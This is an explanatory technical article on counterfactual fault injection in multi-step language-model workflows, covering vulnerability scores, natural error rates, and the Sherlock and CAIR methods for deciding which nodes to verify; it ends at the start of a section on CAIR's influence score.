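# Counterfactual fault injection in LLM workflows: finding the steps whose errors change the result

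## Injecting a fault into one step and measuring what happens

Counterfactual fault injection is a way to find which steps of a multi-step language-model program most affect its final result. The experimenter runs the program normally, deliberately corrupts one step's output, reruns every later step, and compares the two results. Engineers have tested hardware and ordinary software this way for decades. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied the method to programs built from large language models, where an early mistake usually reaches the next model as fluent text with nothing to flag it as wrong.

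A *workflow* is a program that splits a task into several model or tool calls. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each call to every call that uses its output. For example, a workflow that answers questions about company accounts might use one call to extract figures from annual reports, a second to compute with them, and a third to write the answer from both the figures and the computed result. If the question is how fast revenue grew, the first call might return 400 million for 2024 and 460 million for 2025, the second 15%, and the third a sentence saying that revenue grew by 15%.

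Each position in the graph is a *node*, and the nodes in this workflow are an extractor, a calculator and a writer. A *step* is one execution of a node in a particular run. If the extractor runs twice, once for each year's report, the run has four steps on three nodes. In most of the research, each node is an *agent*, meaning a language model with a role and often tools. The accounts workflow uses the same graph for every question. In a *dynamic workflow*, the nodes or their order are chosen during the run or separately for each task, which makes it harder to match steps between runs.

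A *clean run* is an execution with no injected fault, used as the baseline. A *fault* is a deliberate corruption of a node's instruction, input or output. If the experimenter changes the extractor's 460 to 640 and reruns the calculator and the writer, the result is a *faulted run*. The calculator now produces 60%, and the writer will probably repeat it, since nothing in its input contradicts the number. A fault at the calculator may do less harm. If the experimenter changes the 15% to 51%, the writer still receives the two correct figures and may correct the answer.

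*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies dependability engineering's distinction between faults, errors and failures to LLM agents. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. The experimenter injects a fault and counts how often a failure follows.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false statements at the first stage of a real workflow similar to the accounts workflow, a chain of four agents for financial analysis. GPT-4o, which served as the detector, caught 72.0% of them at that stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, by which time raw figures had been turned into calculations and calculations into prose. The final output contained 23.7% of them undetected. These results bear on where to put a *verifier*, an extra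 check on a node's output, such as a second model that reviews it. When Singh and Pawar checked only at the end of the chain, 58.4% of the planted errors survived; when they used the same tools to check each handoff, 16.2% did. Checking everything costs money and takes time, though, so whoever runs a workflow would like to know which nodes are most worth checking.

### The procedure

In its basic form the experiment goes like this:

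1. Run the workflow clean on a task and record the input and output of every step.
2. Choose a node.
3. Corrupt it, for instance by rewriting its instruction, dropping part of its input or overwriting its output.
4. Keep everything upstream as it was. This calls for *replay*: restoring the recorded run up to the chosen step so that execution can continue from there.
5. Rerun everything downstream, meaning every node that depends on the corrupted one, directly or through others.
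6. Score the final result by the same standard as the clean one.
7. Repeat with other faults and other tasks, and average the losses.

The average is the node's *vulnerability score*. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the score is the clean accuracy minus the faulted accuracy. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which uses such scores to place verifiers, defines them in essentially this way, as an expected loss over a mix of faults.

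Whether the comparison is fair depends on small choices in the set-up. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which corrupts messages between agents, is more careful about these than most studies. Its clean runs pass through the same interception code as the faulted ones but leave the messages unchanged, so the injector's presence cannot explain a difference in results. The study also checks that each fault was actually injected. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 318 were not, because the run ended before reaching the chosen message, and the study excludes those runs. Counting them would have made the workflows look more robust than they are. Some results use a slightly different score, the clean-conditional loss, which counts only tasks that succeed in the clean run and measures the share that fail under the fault. A fault cannot cause a failure in a task that fails anyway,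 so including such tasks lowers an ordinary vulnerability score.

Some experiments rerun the steps before the fault instead of keeping them fixed. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that wraps an existing workflow and demonstrated it on a minimal one, in which a planner agent writes a short plan and sends it to a coder agent. The user runs the workflow once without a fault, then turns a fault on and runs the whole task again, so the planner's text can differ between the two runs even before the fault affects it.

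They measure running time instead of correctness. A one-second pause at the handoff lengthened the small workflow by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a simulated software company with many agents, the mean increase was 59.2 seconds and the median 6.6. They interpret this as the delay cascading through later interactions, but a pause doesn't change the message's wording, and part of the mean increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

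### Why rerun the workflow instead of reading its log

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, the answer might have been wrong if the extractor had misread the 2025 figure. We can test this by comparing a clean run with one where that error is injected. The two runs are identical up to the corrupted step, so any later difference comes from either the fault or the randomness of the models that ran again.

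Cleve and Zeller (2000) made the general argument for this kind of experiment in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*. They define a cause as a preceding event without which the effect would not have occurred. Studying the original run cannot show what would have happened without the event, so somebody has to make the change and run the program. Their own technique removes circumstances from a failing run until only those necessary for the failure are left, whereas fault injection adds a mistake to a run that was going well.

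The alternative is to read the record of a failed run and judge where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this task as naming, from the transcript, the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the named step is correct. Agent accuracy is more lenient because only the named agent has to be correct, and that agent may have acted many times.

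Language models are bad at identifying the failing step from a transcript. In *ReCast* (2026), three recent models went through transcripts step by step and named the right step in about 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of transcripts. Accuracy depends heavily on the failing step's position in at least one system, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that step accuracy for this system was 52% for the latest third of failing steps by position, 19% for the middle third and 8% for the earliest third.

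Failures tend to start in early steps. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read 95 failed runs from start to finish under a written protocol. In the larger of the two collections, it placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The reference labels are open to dispute, since Claude placed the origin earlier than the step human labellers had marked as decisive in 37 of 88 runs, and later in 11. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their judgements about which safeguard would have caught an error by rerunning the agents with that safeguard in place.

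The experimenter chooses where to inject a fault, so nobody has to guess its location. But injection measures the harm that errors at a node would do across many tasks, including errors that have never happened, rather than explaining one particular failure, as people try to do when they read a log.

Scoring each node alone takes fewer resources. For example, giving the extractor a hundred reports and counting its mistakes is useful, but it doesn't measure how those mistakes affect the rest of the workflow. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that some behaviour appears only when components work together, and that individually valid outputs can conflict when combined.

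Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how much the effect of a fault can depend on the workflow around the step. On website-administration tasks that had succeeded without a fault, they deleted the message in which a worker agent handed over its evidence. In a workflow with a single line of agents, every run then failed. When they added a direct branch from the same worker to the agent that makes the final decision, 94.4% of runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash still succeeded, because the evidence had another route. Even in the single-line workflow, deleting an earlier message that carried a tool's result back to the worker left 72.2% of runs with that model successful, often because a later tool call fetched the information again.

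### Origins in hardware and software testing

In the 1970s, programmers seeded code with known bugs to see how many their testers would find. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys laboratories that forced false signals onto a chip's pins or bombarded it with heavy ions to flip bits inside it, as well as cheaper software tools that overwrote registers and memory. One use it lists, finding a system's "dependability bottlenecks", is close to what workflow builders want now. For programs, *PIE* (Voas, 1992) separates three probabilities: that a given section of code runs, that it affects the program's data, and that the affected data changes the output. A node's vulnerability score is nearest to the last of these, since injecting the fault ensures the first two. Later tools injected faults into distributed systems and, under the name of chaos engineering,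 into live services. The experiments in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flip two bits in a single randomly chosen model weight for the entire run. Every call to that model then uses the damaged weight, so this kind of fault does not belong to any one step.

### Damage is not frequency

Suppose the accounts workflow gets 90 of 100 tasks right with no injected fault. It gets 40 right with a fault at the extractor (node A), 60 with a fault at the calculator (node B), and 10 with a fault at the writer (node C). The vulnerability scores are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80. Based on these scores, a team that could afford only one verifier would attach it to the writer.

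Spending money to improve the node with the highest vulnerability score may be a poor choice, because that node may rarely go wrong. A node's *natural error rate* is how often it goes wrong without injection. For example, the extractor might err on 4% of tasks, the calculator on 10% and the writer on 1%. Multiplying a node's natural error rate by its vulnerability score gives the expected loss of accuracy from that node's own mistakes.

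| Node | Accuracy with fault | Vulnerability score | Natural error rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, extractor | 40% | 0.50 | 4% | 0.020 |
| B, calculator | 60% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.030 |
| C, writer | 10% | 0.80 | 1% | 0.008 |

The order of the steps is now completely reversed. A calculator mistake is the least likely to make the final answer wrong, but the calculator causes the most wrong answers overall because it makes more mistakes. A perfect verifier on the calculator would keep about three answers in a hundred from being wrong, compared with fewer than one for a verifier on the writer.

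Processor designers make the same calculation when they multiply the rate at which stray particles flip bits in a part of the chip by the probability that a flipped bit there changes the program's output. That probability is zero for the branch predictor, the part that predicts what the program will do next, because a wrong prediction slows the program but doesn't change its output.

The product is an approximation that assumes natural errors are rare, independent of one another, and about as harmful as injected ones. Rarity matters because clean runs already contain natural errors, so the 90% clean accuracy includes some of the damage. If the calculator goes wrong in 10% of clean runs, the full loss is the product divided by one minus the error rate, which is 0.030 / 0.90, or about 0.033. The correction is smaller for the other two nodes, and the order of the three doesn't change.

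Independence matters when one adds up the losses, because a simple sum counts one wrong answer twice if the same badly scanned report causes errors in both the extractor and the calculator. In 34 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second fault that did not stem from the first and also contributed to the failure, though in eight of those the second fault was in the surrounding software. The share among all runs is presumably lower, since one would expect multiple faults mostly in failed runs, but more than a third is still a lot for an approximation that treats errors one at a time.

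Injection cannot show how often errors occur naturally. Hsueh and colleagues made the same point about hardware, writing that the method suits only emulated faults and that the mean time between failures, for example, has to be measured on systems doing real work.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured the errors of each role in a chain of planner, executor and critic that answers multiple-choice questions. Each role chooses an answer, so each can be marked right or wrong. As planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.79% of programming questions wrong. GPT-4o in the same role got 11.02% of those and 40.49% of standardised exam questions wrong. The executor and critic rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, with rates between 0.25% and 1.90%.

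A natural error rate therefore applies only to a node running a particular model on particular tasks. For a planner with an illustrative vulnerability score fixed at 0.30, the expected loss ranges from about 0.002 to 0.12 (at the top end errors are no longer rare, and the corrected figure is 0.20). Most workflows are also harder to grade than Barrak's. A plan or a search query seldom has an answer key, so someone has to judge it, which brings back many of the difficulties of reading logs.

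Ro and colleagues call the nodes that their fault injection singles out "error-prone". The term fits badly because their score estimates how much accuracy the workflow would lose *if* a node erred, not how often it errs. The writer in the example would rank first even though it is wrong only once in a hundred tasks.

### Sampling error and cost

A vulnerability score is an average over tasks, and with 100 tasks it is fairly rough. Each task contributes 1 if the fault turns a right answer wrong, 0 if nothing changes, and −1 if the fault turns a wrong answer right. When no task flips from wrong to right, the calculator's 0.30 is a plain proportion with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), about 0.046, and a 95% interval from roughly 0.21 to 0.39. Flips from wrong to right widen the interval. If 35 tasks go from right to wrong and 5 go the other way, the score is still 0.30, but the standard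 error rises to √((0.35 + 0.05 − 0.30²) / 100), about 0.056. Using the same tasks for both conditions reduces the standard error. With no wrong-to-right flips, it is 0.046, compared with 0.057 for separate samples of 100 clean and 100 faulted tasks.

The natural error rates also have to be estimated, and small rates take many runs to measure. A rate of 1% on 100 tasks is based on a single observed mistake. If we treat the estimates as independent and carry both uncertainties through the multiplication, the gap of 0.022 between the calculator's expected loss and the writer's has a standard error of about 0.013. A hundred tasks would therefore show clearly that the writer is more vulnerable than the calculator, but not which of the two causes more wrong answers, and the reversal in the table is certain only because the example assumes its numbers.

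Repeating a task provides less evidence than running a new one, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhou and colleagues ran every combination three times but calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs, which avoids counting repeated runs as independent evidence.

Each new task costs money because it is rerun once for every combination of node and fault. Ten nodes, three faults and 100 tasks require 3,000 partial reruns, on top of the 100 clean runs. The reruns are partial because they reuse the recorded upstream work. In a simple chain of ten nodes with corrupted outputs, a fault at the first node requires nine new calls and a fault at the last requires none. The average is 4.5, so the reruns take 13,500 calls, compared with 1,000 for the clean runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, which brings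 the total to 12,000 reruns.

Published experiments have used thousands of executions. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks under every combination of three models, three workflow shapes and seven conditions (one of them clean), with three repetitions of each, for a total of 18,900 executions. Ro and colleagues collected more than 15,000 execution traces over more than 100 workflow graphs. The bit-flip experiments in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* used 6,814 executions for 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs per task.

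## Sherlock and the choice of which steps to check

Thousands of reruns are justified when a workflow will go on to handle many more tasks. In many systems, though, a language model acting as planner designs a new graph for each task, and an injection experiment on that graph couldn't finish before the user wanted an answer. In November 2025, Ro and colleagues at Microsoft Azure Research and the University of Texas at Austin published Sherlock, a system that avoids this delay by running the experiment in advance. They injected faults into a large set of example workflows, looked for the positions where faults did the most damage, and turned the pattern into a rule for placing verifiers in untested graphs.

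### The price of checking everything

A verifier for a language model's output usually consists of more language-model calls. The same model may criticise and rewrite its answer, or a larger model may supply the criticism. Another method samples several answers and takes the majority. A judge model can also compare answers from two different models, sometimes after the models have debated. When Ro and colleagues measured these verifiers on instruction-following, coding, maths and tool-use tasks, a single verifier on a single output took up to 28.9 times the latency and 53.2 times the cost of running without one. At that worst-case cost, verifying one node in a workflow of ten equally expensive nodes would raise the total bill about sixfold, and verifying all ten would raise it 53-fold. On instruction, coding and maths tasks, most verifiers returned an output equivalent to the original in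 well over half of cases, so much of the money is spent without changing the output.

More checking also does not reliably improve accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 76.2% when a judge model picked the majority answer from several samples. On GTA, a tool-use benchmark, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.7% when the judge model wrote out the majority answer, probably because the model's specialised training had left it prone to ignoring formatting instructions.

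*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that checked every step of a coding agent on 500 software-repair tasks. At each step, the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.7, compared three candidate actions and chose one. The agent resolved 75.27% of the tasks with these checks and 75.47% without them, and the checks multiplied the cost by 3.35.

### Three faults and their weights

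Ro and colleagues treat a node as having four parts: the context it receives from upstream, its instruction, the model or tool that does the work, and its output. They leave the model or tool alone and corrupt the other three.

| Fault | What the injector does | Failure it imitates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced instruction | Modifies the node's task | Misreading the instruction or the assigned role | 28.63% |
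| Dropped context | Removes some or all of the upstream history | Lost history, missing information from another agent | 18.68% |
| Replaced output | Overwrites the result with a faulty or inconsistent one | Bad reasoning, drifting off the task, syntax and formatting errors | 52.69% |

For a node *n*, the score is

vulnerability(*n*) = E over faults of Δ(*y*, *y*′),

where *y* is the final result of the clean run, *y*′ is the final result after the fault, and Δ is the loss in final accuracy. Written out, it is 0.2863 times the average loss under a replaced instruction, plus 0.1868 times the average loss under dropped context, plus 0.5269 times the average loss under a replaced output.

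Which node comes first can depend on the weights. Suppose final accuracy falls by 0.2 when node P's instruction is wrong, by 0.1 when its context is missing and by 0.6 when its output is wrong. For node Q, the same faults lower accuracy by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Node | Replaced instruction | Dropped context | Replaced output | Score with Sherlock's weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
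| P | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

A team with one verifier would put it on P under Sherlock's weights and on Q under equal weights. If we vary the share of output faults and keep the ratio between the other two fault types fixed, P ranks above Q only while output faults make up more than about 47% of the mix. Sherlock's figure of 52.69% is not far above that.

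The weights come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They examined more than 200 execution records from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 modes, a classification called MAST. Human experts developed the categories from over 150 of the records. OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the rest, after its agreement with the experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 in a test. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

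Sherlock's weights follow exactly from MAST's percentages if the failures are grouped in one particular way. Failures to follow the task or role specification make up 11.48% of all failures in MAST. A second group, made up of lost history, conversation resets, withheld information and ignored input, accounts for 7.49%. A third, made up of task derailment and mismatches between reasoning and action, accounts for 21.13%. Dividing each group's percentage by their total, 40.10%, gives the three weights.

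The fault injector therefore leaves out the other 60% of MAST's failures. Ro and colleagues say they excluded control-flow failures, such as repeating a step or not knowing when to stop, and verification failures, which are the problem Sherlock is meant to solve. That is reasonable for an injector that corrupts a single node's text, but it omits MAST's most common failure, step repetition, at 17.14%. It also omits the 11.65% of failures in which an agent proceeded on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. Those don't look like control-flow or verification failures, and an agent at the start of a workflow seems especially likely to make this mistake.

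Even the MAST count isn't settled. A diagram of the method in the same paper by Cemri and colleagues shows different percentages for the same 14 modes, apparently from an earlier stage of the work. Grouped the same way, they would give weights of about 35%, 38% and 27%, and Q would then score higher than P, 0.42 to 0.27.

Failure frequencies from one set of systems may also fit another set badly. Cemri and colleagues found that AppWorld tended to stop too early and OpenManus to repeat steps. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that different underlying models fail in characteristic ways. Most of the MAST systems ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3, whereas Sherlock's main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller and might well produce more formatting errors, for example.

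### What happened at each position

For the injection experiment, Ro and colleagues used a planner called Flow to design workflows for tasks from three benchmarks, CoTCollection (instruction-following problems that need several steps of reasoning), OMEGA (maths) and HumanEval. They set the models' sampling temperature to 0 to limit random variation and injected faults into every node. They based their conclusions on the combined results from all the graphs and traces, which numbered more than 100 and 15,000 respectively.

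Faults at the last node did the most damage, followed by faults at the first node. Faults in the middle did the least. Sherlock explains that later nodes can often correct a mistake made in the middle, but no node follows the last one to correct its mistakes. Many nodes follow the first one, but if it misinterprets the task, they may carefully answer the wrong question. In the accounts workflow, for instance, if the first node took "revenue" to mean "profit", every later node would work with the wrong figures, though the arithmetic would still look correct.

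Sherlock describes the correlation between a node's vulnerability and its *fan-in*, the number of other nodes whose output it receives, as strong and positive, but gives no coefficient. It suggests that a node combining several inputs is more likely to amplify or pass on upstream errors. *Fan-out*, the number of nodes that receive a node's output, had little or no correlation with vulnerability.

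Other experiments partly support the idea that later nodes repair mistakes. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) corrupted single stages of systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them, and found that the rest of the system sometimes compensated for the fault. But *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single handoffs between two agents and found that upstream errors can persist even when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct them. Later nodes can repair an error, but how likely they are to do so depends on the information they have and how heavily they rely on the message.

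A fault in the middle may also do little harm because the later nodes don't depend on that node's output. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that corrupt steps in a model's written reasoning. If the model is nearly as accurate with the question alone as with both the question and the reasoning, its robustness to a corrupted step is not evidence that it corrected the error, because it may have answered from the question. The same could happen in a workflow whenever a later node receives the original task along with the intermediate results.

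Checking a middle node's output gains little whether later nodes correct that node's mistakes or don't use its output. The difference matters more to someone designing the workflow, who could delete an unused node. To tell the two cases apart, one could remove the node's output and see whether accuracy falls.

### Applying the rule to a new graph

The placement algorithm uses these findings to rank the nodes in the workflow graph. It ranks the last node highest, followed by the first node and then the middle nodes in descending order of fan-in. Given a budget of *k* verifiers, it assigns them to the top *k* nodes.

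One example is a six-node workflow that explains why a company's profit margin changed. A reader node interprets the user's question. Two extractors then collect revenue and costs, a calculator computes the margins, an analyst explains the change using the margins and the raw figures, and a writer turns the explanation into an answer.

| Node | Receives output from | Fan-in | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
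| Writer | Analyst | 1 | 1 |
| Reader | None | 0 | 2 |
| Analyst | Both extractors, calculator | 3 | 3 |
| Calculator | Both extractors | 2 | 4 |
| Revenue extractor | Reader | 1 | 5 or 6 |
| Cost extractor | Reader | 1 | 5 or 6 |

With a budget of one verifier, the writer gets it. The writer comes first even though its fan-in is only 1, because fan-in affects only the order of the middle nodes. A budget of three covers the writer, the reader and the analyst, and a fourth verifier goes to the calculator. The two extractors tie, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to break a tie.

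The rule needs no trial run, because a few lines of code can count the arrows and produce the list as soon as the planner has drawn the graph. It therefore works equally well on a new workflow. All the resource-intensive work happens once for each *domain*, meaning a broad type of task such as coding or maths. For a new domain, Ro and colleagues ask for example workflows with recorded prompts, the output of every node and the correct final answers. They found that their rule held across their own benchmarks, but if another domain shows a different pattern, a user can derive a new rule from these examples.

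The rule is general, but it ignores what the nodes do. Suppose the revenue extractor reads badly scanned reports and misreads one in ten, while the analyst only pastes its three inputs into a template. The graph is the same, so the rule still assigns a verifier to the analyst before the extractor. Ro and colleagues mention that the rule could consider a node's model or function, as long as it uses no feature specific to one workflow, but the version they tested uses only position and fan-in.

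Learning one rule per domain also assumes that the tasks in a domain are reasonably similar. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), which measures how often individual model calls correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones, warns that these rates can differ between groups of tasks. An average over one mix of tasks may therefore be wrong for another. For example, if the rule for coding was learned mostly from short functions, the pattern of vulnerability might change once users start asking for repairs to large programs.

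The planner's instructions narrow the range of graphs further. They require exactly one last node, so the experiment excludes workflows that produce both a report and a spreadsheet. They don't require exactly one first node, although the algorithm assumes one, so a workflow that starts with two independent searches would need an extra rule. They also discourage long chains of dependent steps. A middle node in these workflows is therefore probably only a few steps from the end, and the results may not apply to an agent that takes fifty steps in a row.

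### How much of the pattern comes from the design

The result about last nodes is partly built into the experiment. No node runs after the last one, so when the injector replaces its output with a wrong answer, the final answer is wrong. In a workflow with 70% clean accuracy, this fault lowers accuracy from 70% to zero. Replaced outputs carry 52.69% of the weight, so this fault alone gives the last node a score of about 0.37. For a middle node to match that, the three faults would have to lower accuracy by a weighted average of 0.37, ruining more than half of the answers that had been right.

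We can see from the graph that errors at the last node are dangerous, without running 15,000 traces. Comparing the first and middle nodes is more informative, because later nodes could correct errors at either, so either could have turned out to be more dangerous.

Part of the fan-in result may have a similar cause. Planners that must end with a single node often send several branches into it, so last nodes tend to have high fan-in. A correlation over all nodes would then partly repeat the finding about last nodes, but the algorithm uses fan-in only to rank middle nodes. The dropped-context fault may add to the effect, because a node with five inputs can lose more information when its context is dropped than a node with one.

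A larger gap is that Ro and colleagues use the same fault weights at every node. MAST's percentages show how common each type of failure is across whole systems. They don't show how often a particular node fails, or whether a writer makes the same mix of mistakes as a search tool. Sherlock's scores therefore leave out each node's natural error rate, and those rates reversed the ranking in the accounts example.

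Natural errors cluster differently in different systems. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, the original fault entered while an agent was carrying out actions, and in 24 it entered while an agent was deliberating. In another 13, it entered when the system took in the task. Ten of those 13 came from a single type of system, CaptainAgent, in which a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the agents never saw the real question. A verifier on the manager's message would clearly be worth adding to CaptainAgent, but in the other systems in the collection it would have had very few faults of that kind to catch.

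The last node may deserve a verifier because a good check on the final answer could catch errors from any earlier node, as well as the last node's own. The vulnerability score doesn't account for this benefit. But in Singh and Pawar's financial workflow, 58.4% of the planted errors survived when the only check was at the end, after the raw figures had been turned into prose.

### Placement and the 18.3% gain

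Ro and colleagues compared the placement rule with random placement and even spacing, keeping the budget and everything else the same. The rule reached higher final accuracy with fewer verifiers. They reused two of the benchmarks on which they had found the pattern, CoTCollection and OMEGA, but replaced HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a different set of coding problems. This provides some evidence that the pattern carries over within a domain.

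Both alternatives are weak because neither uses the graph. In a six-node workflow, one randomly placed verifier lands on the last node one time in six, and three cover it half the time, whereas Sherlock's rule always covers it. A rule that always checked the last node and placed the remaining verifiers at random might therefore achieve much of the same improvement. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the first-node and fan-in parts of Sherlock's rule contribute. The test also left out the more compute-intensive method that the rule is supposed to replace, which is to inject faults into each workflow and rank its nodes directly.

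The study's headline figure, an average accuracy gain of 18.3%, compares the full Sherlock system with workflows that have no verifiers. Besides the placement rule, Sherlock includes a learned selector that chooses a type of verifier for each node. It also uses speculative execution, which lets later nodes run while a check is still in progress. Most of the gain could come from having verifiers at all, or from choosing suitable ones, so the figure doesn't measure the value of knowing which nodes are vulnerable.

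A verifier's value also depends on how well it works, and some work badly. *TeamBench* (2026) tested teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier, and found that the verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected. In an experiment on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

We can add this to the expected-loss calculation. Let *v* be a node's vulnerability score and *p* its natural error rate. Suppose a verifier corrects a share *c* of the node's wrong outputs but spoils a share *d* of its right ones. If a spoiled output does as much damage as an injected fault, the verifier changes final accuracy by roughly

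*v* × [*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *d*].

In the three-node accounts workflow, the writer has a vulnerability of 0.80 and an error rate of 1%. A verifier that corrects half of the writer's wrong outputs and spoils 2% of its right ones would change accuracy by 0.80 × (0.005 − 0.0198), or about −0.012, a drop of more than one percentage point. The same verifier would raise accuracy by about one point if applied to the calculator, which has a vulnerability of 0.30 and an error rate of 10%. High vulnerability increases both the benefit of a good check and the harm of a bad one, because wrong outputs at that step do more damage to the final result.

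### Later evidence on position

A preliminary experiment by Zou and colleagues offers the closest support for checking the end. Their coding agent compared alternative actions only at "closeout" steps, the 4% of steps where it was finishing its work. It resolved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the cost of running without checks, compared with 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost when it checked every step. Checking at regular intervals did not bring the same benefit.

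The cost saving is clear, but the difference in accuracy is uncertain. It is 0.6 percentage points, or three of the 500 tasks, and repeated runs without any verifier varied by more than that. The coding agent also works through one long sequence of actions instead of a graph of specialised nodes, so the result supports Sherlock's rule about last nodes but is not evidence about fan-in.

Zou and colleagues then did about as well without using position. They trained a small model to score each proposed action and asked for alternatives only when the score was low. With checks on 3.43% of steps, the agent resolved 77.20% of tasks at 1.09 times the original cost. Their method responds to signs that a particular action is bad, whereas Sherlock's rule chooses which nodes to check before any node has run. The two could be combined, since a low score at a vulnerable node is a better reason to pay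 for a check than either the score or the vulnerability alone.

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) found that fan-in had the opposite effect. They studied how far a shift in expressed values, such as the importance of national security, travels through a group of agents. They disturbed an agent by adding messages from other agents that strongly endorsed or rejected the value. A judge model then scored the final answers, and they divided the change in the final score by the size of the change they had introduced. They repeated this with agents arranged in chains, trees, stars, meshes and layers. Disturbances had larger effects at central agents and at agents with routes to more of the final outputs. But the effect was smaller when the disturbed agent also received messages from many undisturbed agents, because those messages diluted the added ones.

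The disagreement probably comes from where the fault enters. One bad input makes up half of what a node reads if it has two inputs, but only a fifth if it has five. Extra inputs can therefore protect a node from a corrupted message, but not when the experimenter overwrites the node's own output, which accounts for more than half of Sherlock's fault mix. Liu and colleagues also measured drift in opinions rather than loss of correctness. Even so, their result is a good reason not to treat high fan-in as a general sign of danger. A team worried about false information from outside might reasonably give lower priority to a node with many independent sources.

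Their results are closer to Sherlock's at the start and end of a workflow. They conclude that in sequential workflows the agents next to the output pose the greatest risk. They also ran a writing workflow in which a planner, a drafter and a reviser worked in turn, and gave a value-laden instruction only to the planner. The instruction's influence had barely weakened by the final text, which fits the finding that early misdirection persists.

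Sherlock's null result does not settle whether fan-out matters. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted single false claims in six multi-agent frameworks and counted how many agents adopted them over repeated rounds of discussion. Claims spread much more widely from a hub, an agent connected to many others, than from an agent at the edge. In Sherlock's workflows, information flows one way towards a single last node, so a node with one outgoing arrow can affect the final answer just as surely as a node with four. Being a hub matters more when agents keep talking to each other or when the system produces several outputs.

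The strongest evidence against relying on position alone is that models differ in how easily they are influenced. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) exposed selected agents in a chain to coordinated social-media comments and measured how far their judgements moved. Susceptibility varied fourfold depending on which model was in the exposed position, while the arrangement of the chain made no difference. Liu and colleagues compared five models and found that the most susceptible, Gemma 3 27B, responded to other agents' values almost twice as strongly as the least susceptible, Llama 3.3 70B. Sherlock's rule would treat these models alike. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure each agent's response to errors and combine it with the graph and the point where the error enters.

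## CAIR and workflows whose route depends on the query

Sherlock's positional rule needs a complete graph before the run begins, which a dynamic workflow may not have. Suppose the accounts workflow also handles questions about company news. A router reads each query and sends "How fast did revenue grow?" to the extractor, the calculator and the writer. It sends "Why did the chief executive resign?" to a searcher, a summariser and the same writer. A calculator error can ruin the answer about revenue but cannot affect the one about the resignation, so no single ranking of the nodes suits both queries. A router error can also send a query down the wrong branch, which changes which agents run.

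Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) at Fujitsu Research of Europe present *CAIR* (Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker), a method for workflows whose route depends on the query. For each type of query, CAIR ranks agents by *influence*, meaning how much a change in one agent's output alters the final output and the sequence of agents that run. Giloni and colleagues wanted to find the agents that most need guardrails, which are extra checks for harmful text. They estimate that putting guardrails on every model call could triple a workflow's running time.

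### Rewriting one output at a time

CAIR does most of its work offline, before the workflow receives the queries that the rankings are for. The user supplies *representative queries*, one for each kind of task the workflow can perform. Giloni and colleagues call each kind of task a functionality. A language model can draft these queries from a description of the workflow, or the user can group past queries and take one from each group.

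For each representative query, CAIR runs the workflow unchanged and records every agent's input and output. A language model then rewrites the output of one step to differ as much as possible from the original while still being a valid response to the same input. CAIR reruns everything after that step, records the new final output and the new sequence of agents, and repeats this for every other step.

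CAIR's rewritten output can still be correct, whereas Sherlock replaces outputs with faulty ones. For example, a rewrite in a workflow that suggests presents might recommend kitchen tools instead of books, and both lists could be good. The instructions tell the model to make the rewrite as different as possible but also to preserve the "main elements", so some rewrites will diverge much more than others. The score is meant to correct for this.

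### The influence score

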